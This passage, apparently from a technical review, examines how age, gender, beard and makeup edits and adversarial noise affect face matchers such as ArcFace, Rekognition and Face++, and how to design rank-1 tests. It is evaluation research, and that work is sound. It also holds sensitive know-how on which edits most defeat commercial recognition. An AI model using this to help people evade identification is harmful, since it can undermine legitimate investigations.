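The 2024 study also introduced an editor designed to preserve identity. It adds to DreamBooth 30 captioned examples of each attribute and a training term meant to keep the generated pictures close to the original person. On LFW, ArcFace's FNMR at 0.01% was 10% for the original photos, 18% for the female prompt, 10% for male, 13% for old and 12% for young. AdaFace's rates stayed between 4% and 8%.

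These results may not show that the matchers can recognise people despite a change of age or gender, because many of the edits may have failed. The researchers also ran the editor on a third collection, CelebAMask-HQ, and used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each edit had worked. LLaVA identified an old person in only 25% of the "old" pictures and a man in 35% of the "male" ones. The young and female prompts did much better, at 89% and 88%.

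If most of the "old" pictures show someone who doesn't look old, a matcher should have little trouble with them. Let p be the share of edits that worked, m₁ the miss rate for those pictures and m₀ the miss rate for the rest. Then

FNMR = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

If the 25% success rate also held on LFW, and ArcFace missed failed edits at the same 11% rate as pictures with no change requested, an overall FNMR of 13% would mean that it missed 19% of the people who really did look old. If the 13% came from 100 independent pictures, its confidence interval would reach about 20%, and the miss rate for people who looked old could be as high as 47%. The low overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether ArcFace handles ageing well or misses almost half of the people who look old.

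LLaVA was right only 59.3% of the time on 2,459 photos that people had already labelled, with accuracy ranging from 8.5% for the absence of a beard to 96.7% for baldness. But it found an old person in 98% of the "old" pictures from another of the study's editors, which redraws only selected parts of a photo, so a reluctance to call people old can't alone explain the 25%. That editor would have given a much better test of how age affects matching, but its published match rates cover hair, facial features and accessories, not age or gender.

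InstantID, another editor in the same study, produced low error rates with both matchers, but it typically returned the original face with slight variations. LLaVA classified only 16% of its "male" pictures as men. InstantID also failed to find a face in 30% of the input images, so those people were left out of the comparison.

In a 2023 study, Banerjee and colleagues compared their own ageing editor with an older one, IPCGAN, and found a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 11% for theirs and 2% for IPCGAN. The researchers called IPCGAN's rate "spuriously low" because the editor tended to return the original photo when it couldn't change the age. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that IPCGAN was better at preserving identity while changing age. The researchers also used an age estimator to confirm that their own editor's images covered a wider range of ages.

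A failed edit can also raise the miss rate. Talk-to-Edit, another editor in the 2023 comparison, sometimes produced distorted pictures or none at all, and ArcFace missed 99% of the "child" faces it produced at an FMR of 0.01%. Miss rates near zero or near 100% are both reasons to look at the pictures before drawing conclusions about the matcher.

### Ageing a face and reversing it

One way to separate the effect of ageing from damage caused by editing is to make a face older, make it young again and compare the result with the original. The apparent age is back where it started, so any drop in the match score must come from the editing. Yao, Farooq and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Synthetic Face Ageing* for three GAN editors: SAM, CUSP and AgeTransGAN. They started from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, generated faces at ages from the twenties to old age, and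 then returned those faces to their twenties.

On the outward trip, same-person scores fell steadily as the target age rose, while scores between different people barely changed. After the return trip, faces from all three editors had lost some identity. SAM and AgeTransGAN were more stable than CUSP, and AgeTransGAN preserved identity best overall. But two age estimators rated its faces for the age brackets from 40 up as younger than requested. AgeTransGAN may therefore have preserved identity better partly because it aged faces less, while SAM, which came closest to the requested ages, had more change to undo.

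The round trip has the same weakness as an ordinary match rate, since an editor that ignores both instructions returns the original face and scores very well. Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Face Time Traveller*, ran a similar test with ArcFace on a newer set of editors. One of them, HRFAE, had a higher average similarity than CUSP (0.61 against 0.55), even though it missed the requested age by an average of 22 years, compared with 16 for CUSP. Volunteers also rated HRFAE highly for preserving identity, which Kar and colleagues attribute to how little it changes the face.

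An editor can also keep enough of the original picture to restore it later without producing the face that the person grew into. In a test on only five celebrities, Kar and colleagues' diffusion editor, FaceTT, had a round-trip similarity of 0.80, but its aged faces had a similarity of 0.55 to real photos of the same celebrities at the target age.

Kar and colleagues also measured how often ArcFace failed to match an aged face with its original:

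| Age in the results | CUSP | FADING | FaceTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 11% | 18% |
| 25 | 31% | 26% | 6% |
| 35 | 27% | 25% | 2% |
| 45 | 23% | 25% | 3% |
| 60 | 45% | 33% | 13% |

These are FNMRs at an FMR of 0.01%. The paper describes the ages as distances in years, with 35 meaning 35 years added or removed. They are more likely to be target ages, because the paper's user study uses the same six numbers as target ages, and it would be odd for a 35-year change to hurt matching less than a 12-year one. If so, FaceTT's 2% at age 35 includes many adults who needed little ageing, and doesn't show near-immunity to a 35-year change.

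All three editors did badly when asked for a two-year-old, and the 2023 study's own diffusion editor also did badly with children. ArcFace failed to match 14% of pairs of original CelebA photos, 29% when the editor made people old and 56% when it made them children. A child's face has different proportions, so the editor has to rebuild more of it, and it is less clear that anyone could recognise the adult. In the same study, 26 volunteers saw a set of five generated pictures, from child to elderly, and chose the matching person from ten originals. They were right 79% of the time, but each set included adult ages, so this figure doesn't show how well they would have done with the child alone.

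In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025) edited faces in small steps along an age direction and recorded how far they could go before a matcher accepted fewer than 75% of them. They set each matcher's threshold beforehand on a separate standard benchmark. With IResNet50, they could make children much older and elderly people much younger, but could make children only slightly younger and elderly people only slightly older. EdgeFace-S tolerated a wider range of edits for every age group and still accepted children aged to about 30. Both tests used the same editor and starting photos, so the difference comes from the matchers and their thresholds.

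Yao and colleagues also tested ArcFace on pairs of real photos of the same person at different ages, then replaced the older photo in each pair with a synthetic one that SAM had made from the younger. ArcFace did worse as the age gap grew with both kinds of pair, but the decline was slightly smaller with the synthetic photos. Tests with synthetic ageing may therefore make evasion look a little harder than it is.

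### What holds across matchers

Few of the numbers from one matcher hold for another. On LFW, the male prompt in the 2024 study caused more misses than the female prompt with ArcFace (83% and 59%), but fewer with AdaFace (17% and 25%). AdaFace generally missed far fewer people, which suggests that a better matcher gives real protection against these edits. But after the female prompt, it still missed five times as many people as it did with the original photos.

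Banerjee and colleagues list six prompts that impaired matching on both CelebA and LFW with both matchers: male, female, old, bald, black hair and anger. Three of these are demographic edits, which supports the view that changing apparent age or gender can lower match scores in general. But the list leaves out the young prompt. It also includes an angry expression and black hair, and few people would expect black hair to make a person unrecognisable.

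Tests of phone-app filters suggest that reshaping a face harms recognition more than changing its colour. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (2025), the five Instagram filters that harmed recognition most all drastically reshaped the face, while the five that harmed it least mostly altered colours. *FaceFilterSense* (2024) lists FaceApp's "Gender Reverse" among the filters that distorted recognition most. These results are consistent with the idea that gender edits harm recognition partly by reshaping the jaw, brow and nose, but neither study separated those changes from the filters' other effects.

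### Why these results don't give rank-1 accuracy

None of the Banerjee studies used the edited pictures to search a gallery, and a false non-match rate (FNMR) alone can't show how often another photo of the same person would score higher than the photos of everyone else.

With the male prompt on LFW, for example, ArcFace missed 83% of pairs at an FMR of 0.01% and 20% at 0.1%. In a gallery of 100 people with one photo each, 80% of mates would pass the looser threshold, and each of the 99 strangers would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. In about 91% of searches (0.999⁹⁹), no stranger would pass. If the mates' and strangers' scores are independent, the mate would rank first in at least about 72% of searches (0.80 × 0.999⁹⁹).

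In a gallery of a million people, about 100 strangers would pass even the stricter threshold, so the 83% of mates who score below it have practically no chance of coming first. Rank-1 accuracy is therefore at most 17%. An edit that "defeats ArcFace 83% of the time" could mean that a search usually succeeds or that it nearly always fails.

The calculation assumes that every stranger is equally likely to score highly. This isn't true of real galleries, but experiments confirm the direction of the effect. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the mates' scores stay much the same as a gallery grows, while the best-scoring strangers become more similar to the probe. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) simulated people with ten artificial features each, and rank-1 accuracy fell from about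 58% with 1,000 people to under 15% with 64,000. Those features were deliberately weak, and a modern matcher's accuracy would start much higher and fall more slowly.

The number of photos per person also matters. The LFW reference set in the 2024 study averaged just over two photos per person, and the FNMR counts each pair separately, so a search could succeed even when half of the pairs fail.

With an open-source matcher, researchers can calculate both verification and identification results from the same scores. The 2022 experiment included about seven million comparisons between different people. Sorting the scores for each edited photo would have given the matcher's rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of 853 people, with almost no extra computing.

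## What commercial systems have shown

An outsider can't calculate a commercial matcher's rank-1 accuracy from stored embeddings and has to measure it by running real searches. No published experiment appears to have done this before and after an age or gender edit.

Several related experiments provide partial evidence. Researchers have added beards, makeup and long hair to faces and compared the pictures one to one on Amazon Rekognition and Face++. Others altered photos to mislead gender classifiers and checked whether a commercial matcher still accepted them. Researchers' digital attacks on commercial searches have used pixel noise or, in Lo and colleagues' test of Rank One's matcher, colour filters and a pixel cloak. Tests on photos from before and after a gender transition involve real changes of appearance, not edits. These experiments can show whether commercial matchers respond to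 gendered cues and how to run the missing test of age and gender edits against a commercial search. None of them edited apparent age, so evaluators have only the open-source results for age edits.

### Beards, makeup and long hair

Ramesh and colleagues ran their CounterFace pairs through Rekognition, Face++ and four open-source matchers. Each pair shows a synthetic face with and without one feature. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) for pairs that differ by a thick beard, at thresholds meant to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people. It includes AdaFace, one of the better open-source matchers, for comparison.

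| Thick beard on | Rekognition | Face++ | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 56% | 75% | 54% |
| White women | 40% | 70% | 39% |
| Black women | 28% | 48% | 28% |
| Indian women | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| East Asian men | 24% | 48% | 32% |
| Indian men | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| White men | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Black men | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The samples are small, and most cells have only 75 pairs. Rekognition's 55.77% miss rate for East Asian women corresponds to 29 misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 68%. The interval for white women is about 30% to 51%. Even so, the gap between white women and white men is far too large to be chance.

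General damage from the image editors probably doesn't explain the gap. Half of the 20 features, including blond hair, a scarf, glasses and a smile, caused no misses on Rekognition in any of the eight groups. These edits serve as controls, showing that redrawing a face does not by itself push it below the match threshold. The beard edits could still have done more damage than the others, but to explain the gap they would have had to damage mainly women's faces.

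A beard also hides the jaw and mouth, but it does so on men as well as women. A surgical mask hides more of the face, yet on Rekognition it caused fewer misses than a beard in all four groups of women. For white women, the miss rates were 15% with a mask and 40% with a beard. The Face++ results are less clear, since masks caused more misses than beards in three of the four groups. Rekognition's developers may have trained it on masked faces, which would make the comparison overstate the effect of beards.

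The results for East Asian men are hard to explain by gender alone. A beard doesn't make a man look like a woman, yet Rekognition missed 24% of these pairs. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that thick beards are less common among East Asian men and therefore rarer in the training photos. Bearded women are rarer still. The matchers may be less accurate for any change that seldom appears across one person's training photos, including a change of apparent gender.

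Both systems missed many more pairs when the added facial hair was fuller. For white women, Rekognition missed no pairs with a moustache, 13% with a goatee and 40% with a thick beard. Face++ missed 17%, 32% and 70%. A tester who tried only moustaches would conclude that Rekognition can handle facial hair on women.

Adding feminine features to men had much less effect:

| Edit | Group | Rekognition | Face++ |
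|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | East Asian men | 0% | 8% |
| | White men | 2.67% | 5% |
| | Black men | 0% | 0% |
| | Indian men | 0% | 0% |
| Shoulder-length hair | East Asian men | 28% | 52% |
| | White men | 0% | 3% |
| | Black men | 5% | 11% |
| | Indian men | 2% | 0% |

Red lipstick caused no misses on either service. Long hair was a serious problem only for East Asian men, and part of that may come from the edit itself. The same edit made Rekognition miss 12% of East Asian women, though it would hardly change their apparent gender. A more feminine appearance therefore accounts for at most about 16 of the 28 percentage points for East Asian men.

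Makeup leaves the shape of the face alone, while a full gender edit may also change the jaw, brow, skin and hair, so makeup results don't establish that commercial matchers are vulnerable to masculine edits and safe against feminine ones. Combined changes can also reduce recognition more than their separate effects would predict. *The Emperor's New Masks* (Gibson and Smith, 2015) demonstrated this with worn disguises and a commercial matcher that had done well in NIST's tests. The matcher recognised 99.7% of people in a stick-on moustache, women included, and 72.3% of people in dark glasses. It recognised 36.1% of people wearing both, compared with the roughly 72% expected if the two disguises acted independently.

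### From filtered pairs to a real attack

CounterFace includes only edits that passed a check for unrequested changes. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a set without that check, which is closer to what someone with a phone app would produce. Without the check, Rekognition's false non-match rate for thick-beard edits rose from 40% to 82% for white women, from 28% to 92% for Black women and from 19% to 72% for Indian women. For East Asian women, it reached 97%.

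The unrequested changes therefore did at least as much harm as the beard in most of these groups. Some of them may have been gendered, because an editor trained on images where mostly men have beards could easily give a woman a heavier jaw too. If so, the unfiltered pairs are the closest anyone has come to testing a full gender edit on Rekognition. But the published rates don't show which changes occurred, and some could have been damage unrelated to gender. Heavy makeup on men still caused at most 4% of misses without the check.

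In another respect, both sets are easier than a real search, because the two faces in a pair come from the same original picture. If adding a beard lowered such a pair's score from 99 to 97, the pair would still be above the strict threshold. But if the gallery held a different photo of the person and the score started at 98, a similar drop might be enough for the search to miss the match.

The published rates also leave open whether an investigator who looks at the top match would miss most bearded white women or find most of them. In a gallery of 500 people, a bearded white woman's mate would pass the strict threshold in 60% of searches, as in the filtered set, and no stranger would pass it in 61% (0.999⁴⁹⁹). If the scores are independent, rank-1 accuracy is at least about 36%. It could be as high as 84%, because a mate below the threshold can still come first when no stranger passes it.

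AdaFace's miss rates for bearded women are within two percentage points of Rekognition's in every group, so a tester could use it for a cheap trial search before paying for a commercial one. But AdaFace did worse than Rekognition with masks, missing 26% of white women compared with 15%, and a tester could not have predicted Face++'s results from those of either matcher.

### How much depends on the threshold

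To choose the thresholds, Ramesh and colleagues scored 12,000 samples in which the synthetic faces showed different people. On Rekognition, 0.1% of them scored at least 96.59 and 1% scored at least 64.98. The strict threshold of 96.59 is therefore based on only about 12 false matches, and its true false match rate (FMR) could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. Real strangers may also score differently from synthetic ones. If the generator tends to produce similar faces, fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of different real people would score at least 96.59.

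The two thresholds are still useful because raising a threshold can never reduce the number of misses. The results at 64.98 and 96.59 so bound the miss rate at any threshold between them, including Rekognition's default of 80 and AWS's example of 95 for identity checks. The result at 96.59 is also a minimum for the miss rate at 99, the threshold AWS recommends for law enforcement.

| Rekognition threshold | East Asian women | White women | Black women | Indian women |
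|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.98 | 44% | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| 80 or 95 | 44–56% | 29–40% | 17–28% | 13–19% |
| 96.59 | 56% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| 99 | at least 56% | at least 40% | at least 28% | at least 19% |

Lowering the threshold by more than 30 points recovered few of the bearded women, so most of the misses must have scored below 65, far under the stricter threshold. The lower threshold helped much more with masks, cutting the miss rate from 15% to 4% for white women and from 8% to 1% for Black women. An operator who lowers the threshold to cope with masks would see much less improvement with beards.

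On Face++, the corresponding thresholds are 87.78 and 80.40. They are only about seven points apart, but using the looser one halves the miss rate for bearded white women, from 70% to 35%, and lowers it for East Asian women from 75% to 54%. A ten-point drop in score therefore matters much more on Face++ than on Rekognition, where a pair's score could fall from 97 to 87 and remain far above the looser threshold.

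At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, about 63% of searches for someone not enrolled in a gallery of just 1,000 people would return a false match. An automatic search would therefore need a threshold even higher than 96.59 on Rekognition or 87.78 on Face++, which would make it miss more edited faces.

### Edits that hid gender and kept the match

Some privacy researchers have tried to alter photos so that software can no longer tell a person's gender but a face matcher can still recognise them. Success would be evidence that changing a person's apparent gender in a photo need not lower the match score.

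Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to compress a greyscale photo and rebuild it with help from an average male or female face. A gender classifier and a matcher judged the rebuilt photos during training. The total penalty had the form

J = λ_D J_D + λ_G J_G + λ_M J_M

where J_D grows as the picture departs from the original, J_G grows when the classifier doesn't give the intended gender, and J_M grows as the embedding moves away from the original one. The λ values set the weight of each part. The network thus learned to mislead the classifier while leaving the embedding where it was.

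The researchers tested with an unnamed commercial matcher and an unnamed commercial gender classifier, neither of which they had used in training. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the matcher missed at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%.

| Photo collection | Original | Rebuilt with own gender | Rebuilt with opposite gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| AR-face | 5.0% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
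| LFW | 9.7% | 10.0% | 16.6% |

Rebuilding the photos with their own gender, which serves as a control for reconstruction, barely hurt matching. Switching to the opposite gender added between 1 and 7 percentage points to the miss rate. Mirjalili and colleagues conclude that the edit doesn't substantially affect matching, which is fair for a privacy tool. An evaluator might consider the effect more serious, since on LFW the matcher missed two-thirds more pairs than it did after reconstruction alone.

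The edit also often failed to change the gender that the software assigned. The commercial classifier's error rate on LFW rose from 3% to 19%, so it still got the gender right in about four photos in five. If the matcher missed those photos at the control's 10% rate, it must have missed about 45% of the photos whose apparent gender did change to reach the overall rate of 16.6%. The true figure may be much lower, but the matcher's good overall average doesn't rule out one that high.

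A more basic problem with using this result as counter-evidence is that the researchers wanted the altered photo to look like the original to a person. *Gender Privacy* (2018), a follow-up that combined several such networks, reports that a commercial matcher performed almost as well on the altered photos as on the originals. It left to future work whether people can still see the gender. These experiments show that a photo can lose some cues that gender classifiers use and still match, but not that a matcher would recognise a man whose photo had been edited to look like a woman.

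An older method by Othman and Ross (2014) changed faces more drastically by mixing each one with a face of the opposite gender. Their paper's title describes the method as retaining identity, but later tests by Ross's own group found that it did not. Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019) compared it in *FlowSAN* with their newer method, which passes a photo through several semi-adversarial networks in turn. They averaged the results over four photo collections, six gender classifiers and four matchers. The classifiers and the matchers each included one unnamed commercial product.

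| Version of the photo | Gender classification error | Same-person pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 24% |
| Three networks in turn | 49% | 38% |
| Five networks in turn | 64% | 65% |
| Othman and Ross's face mixing | 46% | 91% |

The miss rates are for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. An error of 50% is no better than chance, and at 64% the classifiers assigned the wrong gender more often than the right one.

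Face mixing hid gender about as well as three networks did, but it made the matchers miss 91% of pairs. Much of that loss probably occurred because the mixed photo contains part of somebody else's face, rather than because of the change in gender, so rejecting it may be correct.

The rows for three and five networks show more about how the strength of a gender edit affects matching. The miss rate rose from 38% with three networks, which reduced gender classification to guessing, to 65% with five, which made it choose the wrong gender. This happened even though each network had been trained to preserve the embedding. An ordinary face editor has no such training, so it might lower the match score more for the same change in apparent gender. But five passes through a network also distort the picture more than three, and the published averages include no five-pass control that leaves gender unchanged.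 The averages also combine the commercial matcher with three open-source ones, so 65% is not the commercial matcher's own miss rate.

### A model for measuring rank-1 accuracy

The missing experiment is feasible, since Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) demonstrated an attack on Rekognition's search in *ReFace*. They trained a network to add faint noise that moves a face's embedding away from its original position. No pixel could change by more than 3% of the brightness range, so the faces looked nearly the same to people. Because this noise is so unlike an age or gender edit, the size of its effect doesn't indicate how well such edits would work, but a test of them could usefully copy the design.

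The researchers enrolled one untouched photo each of 500 people. They then searched with a different photo of each person, first without noise and then with it. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 82.0% to 16.4%. They had trained the noise on ten open-source matchers and needed no access to Rekognition's embeddings.

This test is more realistic than CounterFace's pairs because the probe is a different photo, and the search with unedited photos provides a baseline. But that baseline is suspiciously low. Rekognition got 82%, while Rank One's matcher put 99.6% of mates first in a gallery of the same size. Rekognition might have done worse because the web photos were poor or wrongly labelled. Hussain and colleagues report a threshold for their one-to-one test but not for the search, so Rekognition might also have dropped mates that scored below its default threshold of 80. Testers who get a baseline this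 low should find the reason before they edit any photos.

To adapt the design, a tester would replace the noise with age and gender edits at several strengths and add a reconstruction control and a sham edit. With two kinds of edit at four strengths, each of the 500 people would need 11 searches, or 5,500 in all. With its threshold set to the minimum, Rekognition could return a score for everyone in a gallery of this size. The tester could then see how far each mate fell, including those that narrowly lost first place, and calculate how many would be missed at thresholds of 80, 95 or 99.

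For the main comparison, 500 people are enough. If an edit halved rank-1 accuracy to about 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4 points either way. Splitting the results into eight demographic groups would leave about 60 people in each and widen the interval to about 13 points either way.

### What the interface hides

Researchers who don't control the threshold get much less information from each search. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) enrolled 5,000 people in Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure service to test whether someone who stole embeddings could rebuild faces from them and identify the people. They accepted at most five candidates for each rebuilt face. Both services returned only candidates above a threshold the paper calls unspecified, so some searches returned nobody.

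When a search returns no matches, we can't tell whether the correct person's photo narrowly missed the threshold or scored near zero. Wenger and colleagues sensibly reported these empty results separately from searches that returned only the wrong people.

In their test, up to 85% of searches returned a wrong name for some methods of rebuilding faces. Many faces rebuilt with the same method also matched the same wrong person. An age or gender editor could have a similar effect if it gives everyone much the same old or feminine face. A tester should count how many different people the false matches involve, because the overall rate would be the same whether 50 people were each falsely matched once or one person was falsely matched 50 times.

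The study also gives reason for caution about relying on open-source matchers. With the best rebuilding method, the researchers' own matchers returned the right person at least 80% of the time, but the two commercial services did so in under 5% of searches. A large gap is unsurprising because the method had shaped each face to fit one of those open-source matchers. Age and gender edits don't usually target a particular matcher, so they may carry over better to others, as AdaFace's results with beards suggest, but only a commercial test can confirm this.

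Commercial services can change between tests, so a tester can't assume that last year's match scores still apply. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) repeated an earlier audit of how well commercial services estimate gender and age and detect smiles, using the same 1,600 celebrity photos. Accuracy on age had fallen by more than 15% for both Amazon and Microsoft. Small differences in procedure could explain part of the drop, and the audit did not cover matching.

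Recording the version number helps only if the vendor changes it with every update. If all the unedited photos were run in March and all the edited ones in June, an update in between could be mistaken for the effect of the edit. It is more reliable to run the original, reconstructed and edited versions of each photo close together, in random order, and to repeat a fixed set of searches at the start and end of the test. If the scores from those repeated searches differ, the service has changed.

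Contracts also limit the evidence. When Gibson and Smith approached several vendors of highly rated matchers, only one could offer access with minimal restrictions on publication, and their paper doesn't name that vendor. The semi-adversarial studies didn't name their commercial matcher either. Buyers therefore can't tell whether such results apply to the product they are considering, and they can't repeat the test after an update. But buyers have more leverage than researchers, and can insist on a contract that lets them test the product and publish the results.

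Consent from the people in the gallery is another problem. Hussain and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues both used faces from VGGFace2, a large collection of photos that Ramesh and colleagues now list as retracted. A public photo doesn't imply consent to have one's face enrolled in a commercial service, let alone edited to look like another gender. Volunteers can consent, but working with them takes time. Gibson and Smith photographed 325 people, and a full set of disguises took about an hour per person.

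Synthetic faces avoid most of this. CounterFace contains 1,166 invented people, and its makers generated several pictures of each before editing them. A tester with access to those pictures could enrol one per person and search with an edited version of another, which would turn the existing one-to-one test into a search. This would require the generator to have drawn each person consistently, which the tester could check by also searching with unedited pictures. Some faces might still resemble real people, because the generator's prompts used celebrities' names.

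## Whether digital edits predict real changes of appearance

Tests with edited files directly measure how well a face matcher handles edited portraits that someone uploads. The results may not predict how it would handle a person who has aged thirty years, gone through a gender transition or put on a disguise. Only photos of people whose faces have really changed can confirm such a prediction, and researchers have far more of them for ageing than for gender.

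### Natural ageing

Match scores fall as the time between two photos grows, though often slowly. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) compared later photos of its participants with their first ones. Scores declined with every matcher, commercial or open-source, but some declined much more than others, and one commercial matcher's scores fell only slightly. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found the same trend with three neural-network matchers. For the same gap between photos, older people's photos also scored lower than younger people's.

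A slow decline in scores can have almost no effect on search accuracy. NIST reported in 2019 that, with good portraits and 12 million people enrolled, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the correct person first in only about 0.1% of searches. Long-run ageing, facial injury and poor images accounted for much of these failures. Even if ageing had caused all of them, and only 5% of the searches involved a long gap between photos, the miss rate for those searches would be just 2%.

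Applying a threshold raises the miss rate of some products more than others. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of its results in the NIST evaluation, gives a rank-1 miss rate of 0.13% among 12 million mugshots, close to the best competitor's 0.10%. With a threshold at which 0.3% of searches for unenrolled people returned a match, Neurotechnology's miss rate rose to 0.65%, while the best competitor's rose only to 0.12%.

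The same page lists a test with at least 12 years between photos and 3 million people in the gallery, which is the natural benchmark for an edit that adds many years to a face. NIST (2021) also tabulates how misses increase with the time between photos, and ID Tech Wire reports that a later edition measures the effects of ageing and gallery size. Buyers should check a product's results in these tests before paying for edits.

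Older algorithms performed much worse. A 2014 algorithm from NEC failed to match the two John Lennon portraits in Grother's slides, giving them a score so low that one in 500 pairs of different people would reach it.

Children's faces change faster than adults' faces. In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017), a commercial matcher's same-person scores fell by one standard deviation after 4.5 years. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop would raise a 1% miss rate to about 9%. At a threshold with a 0.01% false match rate, the study estimated that 99% of the children would still be matched after 2.5 years with the commercial matcher and after two years with the open-source FaceNet. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) used eight years of photos and a newer matcher, MagFace, and found that correct matches dropped noticeably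 after more than four years.

### Real and synthetic ageing compared

Age edits often cause far more missed matches than these figures would suggest. In the open-source experiments, ArcFace missed from 2% to more than half of the faces edited to look older or younger, depending on the editor and the target age. But those tests differ from NIST's in the matcher, the threshold and the quality of the photos, and the editors also made faces harder to match in ways unrelated to age.

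In the fairest comparison, by Yao and colleagues, synthetic ageing reduced ArcFace's performance slightly less than real ageing did, but a cruder editing tool could reduce it more than real ageing does. Face matchers performed poorly on the youngest edited faces, as they do on real children who grow up.

An evaluator can run a similar check on any matcher. Suppose it misses 1% of pairs taken in the same year and 3% of pairs taken twenty years apart, so real ageing raises the miss rate by 2 percentage points. If it misses 5% of pairs after reconstruction alone and 9% after a twenty-year edit, the edit adds 4 points beyond the errors caused by reconstruction. This is twice the effect of real ageing, so an evaluator relying on the edits would overestimate how many people the matcher will fail to recognise as they age.

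### Faces during hormone therapy

Research on gender transition has relied heavily on one dataset of 38 people who posted YouTube videos of their changes during hormone therapy. The videos cover periods from several months to three years and supplied more than 1.2 million images. Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013), in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?*, introduced the dataset and found that matchers did better with only the area around the eyes than with the full face. Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert (2014), in *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation*, then compared several parts of the face with two commercial matchers, PittPatt and FaceVACS. *A Survey on Periocular Biometrics Research* (2018) lists the results:

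| What the matcher used | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Area around the eyes | 57.8% |
| Full face | 46.7% |
| Nose | 44.6% |
| Mouth | 39.2% |
| Full face, PittPatt and FaceVACS | 37.0% and 29.4% |

The first four rows come from simple methods that describe skin texture. The survey may have swapped the two commercial results. The study's abstract reports that the eye region outperformed PittPatt by 76.83% and FaceVACS by 56.23%. Those margins match exactly if PittPatt scored 29.37%, FaceVACS scored 36.99%, and both differences are divided by 36.99. Either way, both commercial matchers missed well over half of the people. *Periocular biometrics* (2023) reports that face matchers began to fail after only a few months of therapy.

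Hormones probably don't explain all of this. Many of the videos were of poor quality, and the survey shows that blur alone can give the eye region an advantage. On clear photos from another collection, in which nobody's gender had changed, a texture method recognised 99.5% of people from the eye region and 99.75% from the full face. After heavy blurring, it recognised 78% from the eye region but only 31% from the full face.

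Old commercial matchers also performed poorly on bad photos. Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013), in *LBP-based periocular recognition on challenging face datasets*, tested one that ranked the right person first 99.65% of the time on good digital photos. On scanned prints, some of them cracked or yellowed and taken up to 29 years apart, it did so 51.6% of the time. The transition results therefore show that matchers of that period often failed on such videos, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current product would fail.

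Another experiment asked whether hormone therapy changes different people's faces in similar ways, as an editor with a single "gender direction" assumes. Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Robust Transgender Face Recognition*, took 13 people from the dataset whose videos gave the time since therapy began, up to 36 months. They described each face as

x = μ + Aα + Bβ + η

where x is the list of measurements from the image, μ is the average over all images, Aα is the part that stays with the person, Bβ is the part that depends on the stage of therapy, and η is noise. They estimated these parts from 900 images and matched the other 28,575 using only the stable part.

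Rank-1 accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 76.4% for choosing the most similar training image. This gives some support to the idea of a shared change. But the same 13 people appeared in training and testing, often in frames from the same video, so the model was never tested on a person whose transition it hadn't seen. The test also supplied images from many stages of therapy, whereas a real gallery may hold only one photo, taken before therapy began.

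### How the researchers got the photos

The people in the videos had made them mainly to inform other transgender people. In *Feeling fixes* (2022), Keyes and Austin audited the dataset using emails and other records obtained from the university. The university had not considered the project eligible for ethics review. The auditors found no record that the researchers had contacted the people in the videos, and one researcher had acknowledged in an email that the subjects had not given written consent. The project's leader had said that the videos were licensed for reuse, but none of the videos that the auditors could identify were.

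He had also told journalists that the team shared only links and stopped in 2014. According to the records, access continued after that, and the complete video files were still online without a password in April 2021. The team had approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and some recipients appear to have passed it on. From the old links alone, Keyes and Austin found names, email addresses or other accounts in 17 cases.

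Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, also object to the project's purpose. Its leader had publicly raised the possibility that terrorists would take hormones to cross borders undetected. Keyes and Austin call this fear "ludicrous" and connect it with an old prejudice that transgender people are deceivers.

An evaluator shouldn't run a modern matcher on these videos to fill the gap in the evidence. Anyone who needs real transition photos has to recruit volunteers who know what the test is for and can withdraw.

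### A forensic tool on photos from before and after surgery

A more recent study, *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2024), examined two commercial products for sorting the photos on a seized device and tested one of them, Excire Photo AI, on faces. The researchers collected 50 public photos of 25 well-known people, taken before and after gender-affirming surgery.

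Excire can search for some celebrities by name, but it found none of these people that way. Sanna and colleagues then selected each face and searched for similar ones. The tool returned the same person's other photo in very few searches, and it mostly returned other people.

With only 25 people, each one accounts for 4 percentage points, so even an exact count of successes would give only a rough success rate. The tool was also unreliable on faces that had not changed. A search for Brad Pitt found only three real photos of him and two deepfakes, and other searches returned people who looked nothing like the person searched for. The tool did better with 25 people who had undergone cosmetic surgery, which suggests that transition made matching harder. But the photos could also differ in age, hair, makeup and lighting, and Sanna and colleagues had no pairs of ordinary photos of the same 25 people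 to show how much those differences mattered.

### Misses when nobody is evading

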